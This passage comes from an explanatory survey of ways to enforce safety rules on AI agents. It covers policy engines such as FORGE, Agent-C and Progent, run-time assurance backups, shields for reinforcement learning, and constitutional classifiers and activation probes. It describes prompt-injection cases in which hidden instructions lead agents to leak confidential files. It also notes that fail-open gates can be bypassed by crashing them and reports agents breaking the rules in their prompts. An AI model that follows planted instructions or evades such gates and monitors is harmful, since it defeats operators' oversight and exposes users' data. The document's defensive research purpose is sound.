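Ray proves that if the rule language is expressive enough, no program can perform this check on every rule set. Two counters are enough if the rules can raise them, lower them and test whether they are zero. A machine with two such counters and a finite list of instructions, known as a Minsky machine, can carry out any computation. Any program for this machine can be turned into a rule set that executes one instruction each time the agent acts and forbids the action at which the program halts. This rule set forbids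 something only if the program eventually halts. No general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will halt, so none can tell whether an arbitrary rule set forbids anything. A gate can still enforce these rule sets, because it only has to execute one step per action.

Ray also describes a more restricted language in which the check always gives an answer. Its counters can only go up. A rule may compare a counter with a fixed number but never with another counter, and the record for each recipient has to be independent of the others. Two simplifications then make the analysis finite:

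- Once a total exceeds the cap, its exact size no longer matters. With a cap of 500, the checker can treat every total above 500 as 501 and has only 502 values to consider.
- If some trace breaks the cap for one recipient, the transfers to that recipient break it on their own. The checker can therefore examine a single recipient, however many the assistant might pay.

The check may still be slow, but the memory it needs grows only polynomially with the size of the rule set. The restricted language covers spending caps, rate limits, revocation and the requirement to log in before opening a record. It does not cover a rule that a customer's refunds must never exceed their payments, because this compares two running totals. The difference between two rising totals can fall as well as rise, so such comparisons can bring back the counters that made the general problem unsolvable. A gate could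 easily enforce the refund rule, but Ray's method does not guarantee that software can check a rule set that includes it.

### What the guarantee presupposes

The theorem covers only the actions that reach the gate. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some well hidden, and that a rule about sending has to include them all. This is manageable for an assistant with two tools. An agent with a command line, however, can write a script that posts a customer list to a website, and a gate that checks only for calls to the email tool will not detect this. For this reason, *Kairos* places its monitor where data enters or leaves the agent's isolated environment. But a raw command or network request has no labels for recipient and amount, so the system has to infer its meaning. *Tether* does this in a separate component, and a wrong inference there would give the gate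 the wrong action to check.

The agent must also be unable to alter the gate or its stored totals, a condition that both Schneider and *Agenra* state. *Agenra*'s formal results also assume that calls arrive one at a time. If the stored total is 450 and the assistant proposes two transfers of 50 at the same moment, a gate that doesn't process them one at a time could check each against 450 and allow both, bringing the total to 550.

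Even a gate that receives every action needs accurate information about each one. *Agenra* describes a compromised directory that returns the wrong address for a recipient. The gate follows its lookup rule correctly, but the message still goes to the wrong person. The gate also cannot enforce a rule that somebody forgot to write.

Many rules also mention facts that no program can look up. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 benchmarks for the safety and security of agents and found that 68 stated no requirements or only vague goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe". It then analysed the rules for three specialised agents. Ordinary code could enforce 42 of 51 requirements for customer service, 17 of 18 for an in-car voice assistant and 34 of 57 for an assistant that handles medical records. Nearly all of these needed only simple checks,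 such as whether a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it. The overall share, 74 per cent, is probably higher than it would be for agents in general, because two of the rule sets came from the few benchmarks with checkable rules, a language model wrote the third, and all three agents had narrow jobs.

The requirements that code could not enforce concerned matters such as tone, invented information and common sense. One was that an agent should not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, and software cannot determine exactly what counts as asking. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the compensation tool until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". A gate can enforce that, but it would also block compensation for a customer who writes "I want my money back".

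The email assistant's rule about personal data raises the same difficulty. The rule is a safety property because the violation occurs when the email leaves for an unapproved address. Ray's theorem would apply in full if the gate could detect personal data perfectly. Because the gate relies on a fallible judge instead, it can guarantee only that no email the judge flags will reach an unapproved address.

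## Policy engines for AI agents

A policy engine usually determines whether a gate lets an agent's action through. It is ordinary software that checks each proposed action against written rules. Since 2025, researchers have built several of these engines and tested them on agents that handle email, airline bookings and medical records.

### The path of a tool call

Suppose a user asks the email assistant to summarise a supplier's document and send the summary to a colleague. Someone has hidden instructions in the document, and the assistant follows them. It opens a confidential file and proposes an email to an outside address. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, describe an engine called FORGE, which would handle this email in six steps:

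1. Code at the point where the agent passes calls to its tools suspends the email before it leaves.
2. The engine looks up the facts its rules refer to: the tool and its arguments, the user's identity and role, and every earlier message or tool result that may have influenced the email. The identity comes from login credentials, so the model cannot make one up.
3. The engine evaluates its rules. One of them blocks any email to an outsider that depends on both untrusted input and sensitive data.
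4. The engine reaches a verdict. A rule that denies the action overrides any rule that allows it, and if no rule applies, the operator's default does.
5. The engine blocks the email and sends the assistant a message with the reason. The assistant can still send the summary to the colleague.
6. The engine adds the exchange to its log, which later checks will draw on.

FORGE makes each check wait until the log is up to date. Otherwise, the engine could check the email before it had recorded the confidential file, and would find nothing wrong. With 32 agents running at once, the median check still took less than a millisecond.

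An engine can also crash partway through a check. The engine in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) fails closed, so a crash blocks the call. The gates in *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) fail open, so the call goes ahead if a gate crashes. This keeps bugs in the gates from blocking legitimate work, but an attacker who found a way to crash a gate could bypass it.

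A policy engine that fails closed can still allow calls that no rule matches. The engine from Mondl and colleagues blocks calls when an error occurs but permits any call that no rule forbids. The engine in *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) is stricter and blocks every call that no rule allows.

Missing information can make a single rule fail open too. Two of Mondl and colleagues' rules for a medical-records agent check whether the user has confirmed an entry. One blocks the entry unless a confirmation is on record. The other blocks it only if the record explicitly marks the confirmation as missing, so it lets the entry through when the engine has no record.

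### Why the rule sits outside the prompt

An instruction in the assistant's prompt can't block anything, because the model processes it as more text alongside the user's messages and the supplier's document. In one of FORGE's tests, a GPT-4.1-mini agent sent top-secret plans to an attacker in all five trials, despite an instruction in its prompt not to leak data. With FORGE's rules, the attack failed every time, and the agent still completed a harmless version of the task. Five trials is a very small sample, but whether FORGE allows an action does not depend on how persuasive the document is.

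More capable models also break rules in their prompts. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a shop's customer service agent. Its instructions allowed refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card. A customer who had paid by credit card insisted on a refund to PayPal, and the model attempted it. With the researchers' policy engine, Agent-C, the model refused and passed the case to a person.

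A customer can also mislead a model about the facts. In one airline task that Reddy and colleagues examined, the customer gives a false time to make a forbidden cancellation look allowed. Agents without gates handled this correctly in at most 1 of 16 attempts. Agents with gates did so in all 16, because the gate read the booking from the database. A clearer rule in the prompt would not have helped, since the model had the wrong facts.

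### What each kind of rule needs to know

Rules differ in how much information the engine needs to check them.

| Kind of rule | Example | Information needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed permission | The agent may read email but not send it | The name of the tool |
| Condition on one call | Ask the user before any transfer to someone outside the family | The call's arguments |
| Order over time | Identify the customer before opening an order | Earlier calls and their results |
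| Provenance | Send outsiders nothing that draws on both a stranger's document and a confidential file | Where each piece of information came from |

Fixed permissions are the easiest to check. Operators often combine them with a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and network addresses an agent can reach. Both are coarse controls. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox allows outgoing mail, hidden instructions can still get the agent to send sensitive data in a plausible email.

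*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) adds conditions to individual calls. Each rule has a trigger, a check and a response. In one example, a user asks an agent to transfer $100 to their son Bob, but a later transfer might go to a new employee who is also called Bob. The trigger is a transfer, the check is whether the recipient is outside the family, and the response is to ask the user. A rule can also stop the agent, substitute another action or make the model re-examine its plan.

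Progent adapts the conditions to each task. An agent asked to summarise unread emails, for example, has no reason to send any. A language model writes a list of permitted calls for each request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Hidden instructions could mislead this model too, so a solver, a program that answers logical questions exactly, checks each proposed change. A change that only removes permissions takes effect at once, but one that adds any needs approval. On the AgentDojo security benchmark, 6 per cent of changes needed approval, and the attack success rate fell from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent.

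The approval step is very important here, but operators can set Progent to approve everything automatically. Progent also checks only tool calls, so it does nothing about attacks on the agent's written replies, as *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes.

Agent-C adds rules about order. One of them requires a shop's agent to identify a customer before it opens that customer's order. In simplified form, for every order *o* and time *t*:

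> if the agent opens *o* at *t*, then at some *t*′ < *t* it identified the customer who owns *o*

The ownership condition stops a logged-in customer from accessing someone else's order. Agent-C applies the rule while the model is still writing the tool call. If the call would break the rule, Agent-C makes the model go back and write a different one, such as the missing identity check. This requires access to the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word. If a vendor does not provide them, Agent-C rejects the whole call and prompts the model to try again.

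Provenance rules track where information came from. CaMeL, a 2025 design that *CaMeLoT* (2026) summarises, splits the work between two models. One receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. The other reads documents and web pages, but it can only supply values for the plan, such as an address, and cannot give the planner instructions. The software that runs the plan tags each value with its source and who may read it. If hidden instructions in a document change the address, the new address still carries that document's tag, so a policy can block anything from being sent there.

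FORGE works with an existing agent and infers provenance from its log. If an email depends on a message that depends on a confidential file, the email inherits the file's label, however many steps lie between them. FORGE cautiously assumes that everything in the conversation so far may have influenced what the model writes next, so it can block an email that contains nothing from the file.

Labels also help with actions that are harmful only in combination. In an example from *Tether*, an agent uploads a harmless status report to a website, copies a confidential inventory into the report, and then uploads the report again. The two upload commands are identical, so a check on single calls would have to treat them alike. Tether allows the first and blocks the second because the copy gave the report the inventory's label. Tether infers such copying from the files a command reads and writes.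 If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether assumes data passed between them.

In tests on two sets of coding tasks, Tether blocked every attack it could trace, with false-alarm rates of 2.3 and 5.0 per cent. These figures exclude runs that involved databases or background programs, which Tether can't trace in detail. It can detect such activity and block all of it, but that would also stop legitimate uses.

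### Effects on task success

In several tests, agents completed more tasks with an engine that blocks some of their actions than without one. The largest gains come from Soteria, an engine that He, Desai and colleagues (2026) introduce in *SOTERIA*. The table shows results from two versions of τ-bench, a benchmark in which a language model plays the customer of a shop or an airline.

| Engine | Tasks | Agent's model | Success without engine | Success with engine |
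|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-C | 115 retail | Qwen3-32B | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Agent-C | 115 retail | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Four hand-written gates | 50 airline | GPT-4o-mini | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| FORGE | 50 airline | Average of three models | 74.7% | 81.5% |
| Soteria | 50 airline | Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.0% | 88.0% |

Reddy and colleagues, who wrote the four gates, explain how blocking can help. The benchmark's airline software accepts any well-formed request, including those the airline's rules forbid. If an agent wrongly cancels a ticket, no error appears, but the database is now wrong and the task has failed. Of GPT-4o-mini's failures, 78 per cent were silent in this way. A gate refuses the forbidden request instead, and the agent can then try something else. The agent doesn't always recover. In one task the same gate kept blocking it, and it failed all five attempts.

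The improvement held up when Reddy and colleagues repeated the experiment with 15 new runs per task. In a smaller test with GPT-5.2, success rose from 61.2 to 71.6 per cent. The gates did not improve success on eight retail tasks, where the shop's software already rejects forbidden requests. The researchers wrote the gates and tested them on the same 50 airline tasks, so the gain might be smaller on new ones. Some of the gain may come from the explanation that accompanies each refusal rather than from the block itself.

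Agent-C's evaluation compared it with other controls on the same rules. With Qwen3-32B on the retail tasks, an unrestricted agent followed the rules in 38 per cent of tasks. A judge model called DynaGuard raised this to 77 per cent, AgentSpec to 84 and Agent-C to 100. Kamath and colleagues also wrote 17 retail tasks in which the customer tries to get the agent to do something forbidden. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful goal in 5 of the 17 without an engine and in none with Agent-C. Agent-C's checks made Qwen3-32B take 44 per cent longer per ordinary task.

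FORGE's results on AgentDojo show a much larger loss of useful work. Palumbo and colleagues started with a GPT-4o agent whose only defence was to have the user's request repeated after each batch of tool results. It completed 83.7 per cent of ordinary tasks, and 14.1 per cent of attacks succeeded. FORGE's provenance rules cut successful attacks to 0.9 per cent, but the agent then completed only 62.5 per cent of ordinary tasks. A stricter policy forbids any consequential action once the agent has read something untrusted. It cut successful attacks by a further 0.3 percentage points, to 0.6 per cent, but lowered task completion by about 29 points, to 33.2 per cent.

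Soteria is meant to keep agents from getting stuck by making them plan first. The agent writes a plan with branches for different circumstances, and a program verifier checks that every path obeys the rules and avoids dead ends. For example, the verifier would reject a plan that cancels a booking without checking whether the customer has already flown part of it. It can also require later steps, such as reading a file back after writing it, which a gate cannot force an agent to take. Because the agent may stray from its plan, a monitor still checks each call. If the monitor blocks one, the agent can look in the rest of the plan for an alternative.

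He and colleagues tested Soteria with four models on 207 tasks: the airline tasks, 114 retail tasks and 43 longer tasks with files and documents. They compared it with agents that had no engine and with agents monitored by a judge model, AgentSpec or another rule-based monitor. Soteria's average success rate was 1.7 times that of the best alternative, and its agents never violated a specification.

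The factor of 1.7 is probably due in part to weak baselines. In Soteria's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 completed only 53.5 per cent of the retail tasks without an engine, even when rule violations were ignored. In FORGE's tests on the same benchmark, the older Claude Opus 4.5 completed 88.4 per cent without an engine, close to the 90.4 per cent that Opus 4.6 reached with Soteria. He and colleagues ran their models at a low reasoning setting, which may explain some of the difference. Planning also raised the cost of an airline task with Opus 4.6 from 32 to 80 cents.

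The absence of violations is weaker evidence than it may seem, because Soteria's monitor enforces the same specifications that the researchers used to count violations. A working monitor will therefore always score zero. While auditing the results, He and colleagues found and corrected some wrong or missing specifications.

### From written instructions to executable rules

Most organisations write their rules in ordinary prose. Mondl and colleagues built a pipeline that turns an agent's prompt, its tool descriptions and any policy documents into rules in Cedar, Amazon's open-source language for specifying who may do what. A language model drafts the rules and two critics check them.

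The hard critic is ordinary software that rejects rules with faulty syntax, rules that mention nonexistent tools or fields, and rules that could never have any effect. It also checks for rules that contradict one another. The soft critic is a language model that compares the draft with the original wording and scores it against a list of criteria. The drafting model then revises the draft using feedback from both critics. A well-formed rule with the wrong meaning will pass the hard critic, so only the soft critic can catch it, and the soft critic sometimes makes mistakes.

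Mondl and colleagues tried the pipeline on the medical-records policy that Hong and colleagues had written for their own study. By their count it has 88 rules, of which Hong and colleagues had programmed 23 by hand. The pipeline covered more of them, but comments in the published Cedar code show that several changed meaning on the way:

- "Retrieve only what's needed" became a ban on requests for more than 50 records. The number is the researchers' own rule of thumb.
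- The rule against backdating compares only calendar dates. An entry dated ten hours too early passes if it falls on the same day, while just after midnight an entry dated ten minutes earlier does not.
- The original policy tells the agent to confirm whether a repeated entry is intended. The Cedar rule forbids repeated entries altogether, because the recorded data contained no such confirmations.
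- Before the agent prescribes a drug, the user has to confirm that they have reviewed the patient's allergies. The software looks for words such as "allergy", "checked" or "none" in the user's messages, so "I haven't checked the allergies" might well count as a confirmation.

The pipeline left out rules that need judgement, such as those on how the agent presents its clinical reasoning or which requests for patient data it should refuse.

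The finished rules were also very restrictive. Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded runs through them, and among ordinary tasks done by an agent without guardrails, the rules blocked all 89 runs in which the agent tried to write to a medical record. The researchers present this as evidence of wide coverage, but a single rule against all writing would have scored just as well, and they did not measure whether an agent could still do its job under these rules. They do warn that developers tend to switch off protections that interfere too often.

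Other attempts at translation have had mixed results. Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write Agent-C's retail rules from the shop's policy, and a Qwen3-8B agent did exactly as well with those rules as with the hand-written ones. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote AgentSpec rules for robots, 96 per cent of the cases the rules flagged were real hazards, but they missed 29 per cent of the hazards.

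### The written rule and the intended one

The main objection to policy engines is that they enforce a rule as written, which may not be what its author meant. In Reddy and colleagues' study, a gate for cancellations blocked 161 requests, all correctly, while a gate for baggage changes blocked 42, of which 40 were legitimate. Both gates ran exactly as programmed, so even a perfect guarantee of enforcement would not have protected the operator from the mistake in the baggage rule.

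Mathematical proof can rule out some errors in policy code written by language models, but not all. In *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025), language models turn a written request into policy code and conditions the code must meet. A verifier then proves that the code meets the conditions. If both contain the same misreading of the request, the proof still succeeds. VeriGuard can ask the user about ambiguous points, but if no user is available, it chooses the most plausible interpretation. When the policy is in use, another language model extracts the facts the code needs, and the proof does not cover mistakes in that step.

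*Tether* lets people who write rules prove more general statements about them, for instance that an agent can never use the network after it has read a sensitive file. Proving such a statement is a better way to check that the rules do what their writers intended, because one short statement is easier to get right than a long list of rules, though someone still has to decide which files are sensitive.

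Instructions in a prompt can misstate their author's intent just as easily, and a model may not follow them. An executable rule always gives the same result for the same facts, so people can test and correct it. Reddy and colleagues found the faulty baggage gate by comparing the requests it had blocked with correct solutions to the tasks, and an operator could have someone review a sample of blocked calls in the same way. Wrongly allowed calls are harder to find because they look like the other allowed calls.

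When a rule requires judgement, FORGE lets it call a classifier, so the gate inherits the classifier's errors. *Tether* also does not cover attacks that break no rule about where data may go. For example, a coding agent could put a subtle error into a file it has permission to edit. A formal rule could stop that only by forbidding edits the agent needs to make.

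## Backup controllers where blocking is itself dangerous

When a gate blocks a payment, the money stays where it was. Ray relies on this and models a blocked tool call as a step with no outside effect, which can never break a rule by itself. But if a car enters a bend at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and a gate blocks the command to turn, the car goes straight and leaves the road. A vehicle control must therefore supply a safe action whenever it rejects an unsafe one, and must step in while a safe action still exists.

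### A simple controller behind a complex one

Engineers often use the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in a 2001 article. A high-performance controller that nobody has managed to verify runs the system most of the time. A second controller, simple enough to verify, serves as a backup. A switch gives control to the backup when the high-performance controller's next command might put the system in a state from which the backup could not recover it.

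Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with the example of sorting a list. A fast but unverified program sorts the list, while verified code prevents it from adding, deleting or changing any item. The verified code then checks that the output is in order, which is much easier than sorting. If the output is wrong or late, a slow but verified program sorts the list instead, so the final list is always correct.

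A steering command is harder to check, because there may be no way to tell whether it is correct. Sha's switch checks only whether the backup could still keep the system stable after the command. If the backup might not be able to, the switch rejects the command. Otherwise it accepts the complex controller's command without proof that it is correct. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller is supposed to keep the aircraft within the conditions that the secondary one can handle.

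This requires no knowledge of how the complex controller works, so it could be a neural network or a person. Engineers must still verify that the controller's faults cannot corrupt the switch or the backup, and that the backup works correctly and responds in time.

### When the switch has to act

In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) describe a car two feet from a wall and moving towards it at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can save it. The switch therefore has to work with a smaller set of states than those in which nothing has gone wrong so far. This smaller set is the recoverable region:

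> *R* = all states from which the backup controller, if it took over now, would keep the system within its limits from then on

The region depends on the backup. A car with weak brakes has a smaller one than a car with good brakes.

Take a car whose backup controller simply brakes in a straight line. At speed *v* and with braking *a*, it needs *v*²/2*a* to stop. If *t* seconds pass between the decision to switch and the moment the brakes take effect, the car covers another *vt*:

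> distance needed = *vt* + *v*²/2*a*

At 20 m/s with 5 m/s² of braking, the car needs 40 m to stop. A delay of half a second adds 10 m, so the switch must happen at least 50 m from a fixed obstacle. At 10 m/s the total is 15 m, so the switching point has to change with speed.

Now suppose the distance sensor reads 5 m too long. When it shows 50 m, the obstacle is 45 m away. The car travels 10 m before the brakes take effect, which leaves 35 m to stop. It reaches the obstacle at √(20² − 2 × 5 × 35) = √50, or about 7 m/s (25 km/h). An engineer who knows that the sensor can be wrong by 5 m would set the switch to act at a reading of 55 m. But the sensor may also read 5 m too short, in which case the car starts to brake 60 m from the obstacle, half a second earlier than it had to. Each safety margin reduces the space in which the complex controller can operate.

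A short formula is enough here because the car moves in a straight line. For more complicated machines, engineers may be unable to work out the recoverable region in advance. Hobbs and colleagues describe software that instead simulates the backup manoeuvre from the current state and switches to it before it would fail. The simulation must end in a state the system can safely stay in, such as a car at rest or an aeroplane circling clear of obstacles. Long simulations are more sensitive to noise and to errors in the model.

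### Ground collisions and the aviation standard

US Air Force F-16 fighters have used this method since 2014 in a system called Auto GCAS, which prevents crashes into the ground. Here the unverified controller is the pilot. The system projects the path of a recovery manoeuvre, in which the aircraft rolls until its wings are level and then pulls up hard, and compares it with a stored terrain map. It takes over when that path would pass too close to the ground.

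In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS took control and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. This was a clear success, but one rescue is not enough to estimate how often the system would fail.

The designers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance. Pilots can turn the system off, and one indicated that they would probably do so after a single false recovery. To decide how late the system should act, researchers in 1995 had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the designers set the limit at 1.5 seconds before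 the last moment when a recovery would still clear the ground. They count a recovery that starts within those 1.5 seconds as justified and an earlier one as a nuisance.

The backup can itself be dangerous. The designers disabled the system during aerial refuelling because a sudden pull-up could cause a collision. They also disabled it during landings, at very low speeds and after a failure in any equipment it depends on.

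Aviation has a standard for such systems, ASTM F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). ASTM, an international standards organisation, wrote it mainly for unmanned aircraft. Manufacturers normally have to show that each component was developed to strict rules, which is difficult for a neural network. F3269 describes an alternative called run-time assurance, in which trusted components monitor the untrusted one and replace its output when necessary.

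The standard uses two boundaries. If the aircraft crosses the outer one, the system has failed. The inner one is the point at which the switch must act, early enough to keep the aircraft from reaching the outer boundary. In the braking example, the outer boundary is the obstacle and the inner one lies 50 m before it. Designers have to account for every delay between the sensor reading and the end of the recovery. They also have to compute the system's coverage:

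> coverage = (states that some backup can handle) ∩ (states in which some monitor can detect trouble)

A backup doesn't help in a state where no monitor would trigger it, so the aircraft may rely on the system only in states that both the monitors and the backup cover. ASTM also recommends setting an acceptable false-alarm rate and preventing rapid switching between controllers. It warns designers not to use run-time assurance to make up for a badly designed controller.

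### Shields that plan ahead

The backup idea is also useful while a controller is still learning. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and gradually favours those that earn a reward, so it may crash many times before it learns not to. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues prevent this with a shield, software that restricts the learner to actions from which it can always stay safe.

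The gate for a spending cap needs only the record of past transfers, because the forbidden event is itself an action that the gate can refuse. Driving over a cliff is not a single action of that kind. By the time the car reaches the edge, the last useful chance to brake has passed. A shield therefore needs a model of how the surroundings can respond, which it uses as follows:

1. Engineers write down the safety rule and a rough model of the surroundings, each with a finite number of states, and software combines them.
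2. The software marks every combined state that breaks the rule.
3. It then marks every state from which the surroundings could force the system into a marked state, whatever the system did. It repeats this step until it finds no more.
4. During operation, the shield allows only actions that are certain to lead to an unmarked state.

Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a water tank that must never run dry or reach its limit of 100 litres. Up to 2 litres a second flow in when the valve is open, and the outflow may be zero. To limit wear, the valve must stay open for at least three seconds once opened, so opening it could add 6 litres. The shield therefore prevents the valve from being opened when the level is above 93 litres. The combined model has 602 states, and the software computed the shield in less than a second.

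A shield can give the learner a list of allowed actions, or it can wait for the learner to choose and replace the choice if it is unsafe. The second method also works on a finished controller. In a simple driving simulation, a shielded car never crashed and learned faster than an unshielded one, which was still hitting walls at the end of training. In the Atari submarine game Seaquest, the shield enforced two rules about when to surface, and the learner's performance did not change. These were all small simulated worlds that the researchers could model well.

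### Shields that accept some risk

A strict shield blocks any action that could lead to disaster, however unlikely. In traffic this might rule out almost everything, since another driver can always do something reckless. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, work with probabilities instead. For each available action *i*, their software computes *p*ᵢ, the chance of disaster if the learner takes that action and then acts as safely as possible. If *p*\* is the lowest of these values, the shield allows action *i* when

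> *δ* × *p*ᵢ ≤ *p*\*

where *δ* is a number between 0 and 1 that the operator chooses. With *δ* at 0.5 and a safest action that carries a 1 per cent risk, the shield allows actions with a risk of up to 2 per cent. At 1 it allows only the safest actions, and at 0 it allows everything. The safest action always passes, so the learner is never left without a move.

Jansen and colleagues tested the shield on the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player collects dots and avoids ghosts. They first learned how the ghosts move by observing them in small mazes. These are the shares of games won during 300 games of training, in mazes that mostly grew with the number of ghosts:

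| Ghosts | Won without shield | Won with shield |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 84% |
| 2 | 4% | 40% |
| 3 | 1% | 7% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% |

The shield looked only ten steps ahead, too few to stop three or four ghosts from surrounding the player. It still improved the average score in every maze. Looking further ahead takes more computation, and the shield for the largest maze had already taken about six hours to compute on one processor. In a simulated warehouse, where a forklift had to avoid other forklifts, a shield at the eight crossings nearest the exit raised the success rate from 16 to 71 per cent.

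The formula limits the risk of each action but not the total risk. Each *p*ᵢ is calculated as if the learner will act as safely as possible afterwards, but the learner may take another permitted risk at each later step. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, show that such a shield can let the overall risk exceed any limit the operator had in mind. They also prove that no shield can both guarantee a limit on the overall probability of disaster and leave alone every controller that already respects that limit.

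The proof uses an example much like this one. A coin toss sends a robot into one of two corridors, and in each it can either stop or take an action that is certain to end in a crash. The rule allows a crash probability of at most 50 per cent, so a robot that would crash in only one of the corridors obeys it. A shield that never interferes with robots that obey the rule has to allow the crash in both corridors. It would therefore also allow a robot that always crashes, because when the robot is in the left corridor, the shield has no information about what it would have done in the right one. For the same reason, monitors cannot enforce some secrecy rules.

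A shield can keep the guarantee if the choice of which of the two crashes to allow is fixed in advance, but it will then interfere with some robots that obey the rule. Heck and colleagues build shields of this kind from recorded runs. With more recorded data, the shields allow more actions without exceeding the limit. In experiments they were much more permissive than other shields with the same guarantee, but they can need a very large amount of data.

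### Trusting the model and the sensors

All these guarantees hold only if the model is right. Suppose the road in the braking example is wet and the brakes slow the car at only 2.5 m/s². The switch acts at 50 m, the car has 40 m left after the delay, and it hits the obstacle at √200, or about 14 m/s (51 km/h), even though every component worked as verified. Engineers can allow for a range of braking strengths, but this requires a larger margin. Shields have the same weakness. Alshiekh and colleagues' method counts any event that the model excludes as a win for the shield, so the proof does not cover what happens after such an event.

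The sensors are often a bigger problem. Auto GCAS can use a stored map because mountains don't move. A self-driving car has to detect other vehicles and pedestrians, which is difficult without machine learning, as Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) point out in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. The simple, verified monitor then depends on a component that nobody can verify. A margin of 5 m makes up for a distance error of 5 m, but no margin helps if the camera system fails to detect a pedestrian. F3269 requires checks on the data before they reach the monitor, which would catch a compass reading of 400 degrees but may well miss a plausible but false picture of an empty road. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest relying less on any one perception system, for instance by using several different ones.

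For most language-model tasks, nobody has a suitable model of the environment. Ray notes that shields assume a finite model and a program that can determine exactly whether a state is safe. The braking calculation needs a speed, a distance, a delay and a braking rate. No comparable calculation predicts how a supplier will react to an email, or which sentence in it will ruin a negotiation. These tasks also have no equivalent of braking that would end them safely from any point.

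Blocking a tool call is usually safe enough that an agent doesn't need a backup controller, but sometimes the block itself causes harm. Suppose an agent is moving a company's customer records to a new database and has deleted the old copy before finishing the new one. If a gate blocks its next action, the company has no usable records. Ray's theorem leaves out this harm because it counts only the actions that take effect, not the consequences of blocking one. An engineer can prepare for this job with a rule that the old copy must stay until the new one has passed its checks, and a tested script that switches back to the old copy. The rule keeps the agent inside a recoverable region, and the script is the backup controller. Both depend on knowing in advance how a database move can go wrong and how to undo it. Nobody can know this for a task as open-ended as managing someone's correspondence.

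## Classifiers and activation probes that screen conversations

A policy engine can check whether a recipient is on an approved list, but not whether an answer about chemistry has turned into instructions for a weapon. Developers use classifiers for that, which are trained models that score how likely text is to be harmful. A classifier becomes part of a gate if software cuts off an answer as soon as the score gets too high.

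### Training a classifier from written rules

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how Anthropic built a system of this kind to block help with chemical weapons:

1. The developers write a "constitution", a list in plain language of what to block and what to allow. Acquiring restricted chemicals is on the forbidden list, and explaining high-school chemistry is on the allowed one.
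2. A language model that has had no training in refusing harmful requests writes example requests for every category, with harmful and harmless answers.
3. Software varies the examples by translating them, rephrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks. The developers also add a large pool of ordinary, harmless text.
4. They train a language model to tell the harmful examples from the harmless ones.
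5. In use, the classifier gives a new score after each token (a word or part of a word) that the main model writes. When the score exceeds a threshold, the answer stops.

The developers can cover a new danger by adding a category and generating more examples, without waiting for real cases. They need the allowed list because a classifier trained on few examples of harmless chemistry may learn to block the vocabulary of chemistry. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), an openly available classifier for requests, extends this approach by pairing each harmful subcategory with harmless requests on the same topic and in similar words, so that only the intent or framing differs.

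With Anthropic's classifiers, the system refused over 95 per cent of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14 per cent without them. The classifiers also raised the refusal rate in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7 per cent.

### Activation probes

Much of that cost comes from running a second language model over text that the main model has already processed. An activation probe reuses the main model's work instead, by reading the activations that every layer computes for each token. The simplest probe, called a linear probe, multiplies each activation *h*ᵢ by a fixed weight *w*ᵢ, adds up the results with a constant *b*, and passes the sum through a logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1:

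> *z* = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*
>
> score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

A sum of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a sum of 3 gives 0.95 and a sum of −3 gives 0.05. Developers find the weights by training on examples labelled harmful or harmless.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) calculate how much computation a probe needs for a model with 46 layers of 4,096 activations each. The probe performs one multiplication and one addition per activation, or about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

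In training, they average *z* over 16 tokens so that one odd token cannot set off an alarm. They also weight the highest-scoring tokens most heavily. Without this weighting, a probe trained on answers that start harmlessly and turn harmful later would learn to treat the harmless openings as suspicious. On about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts, the probe did almost as well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model.

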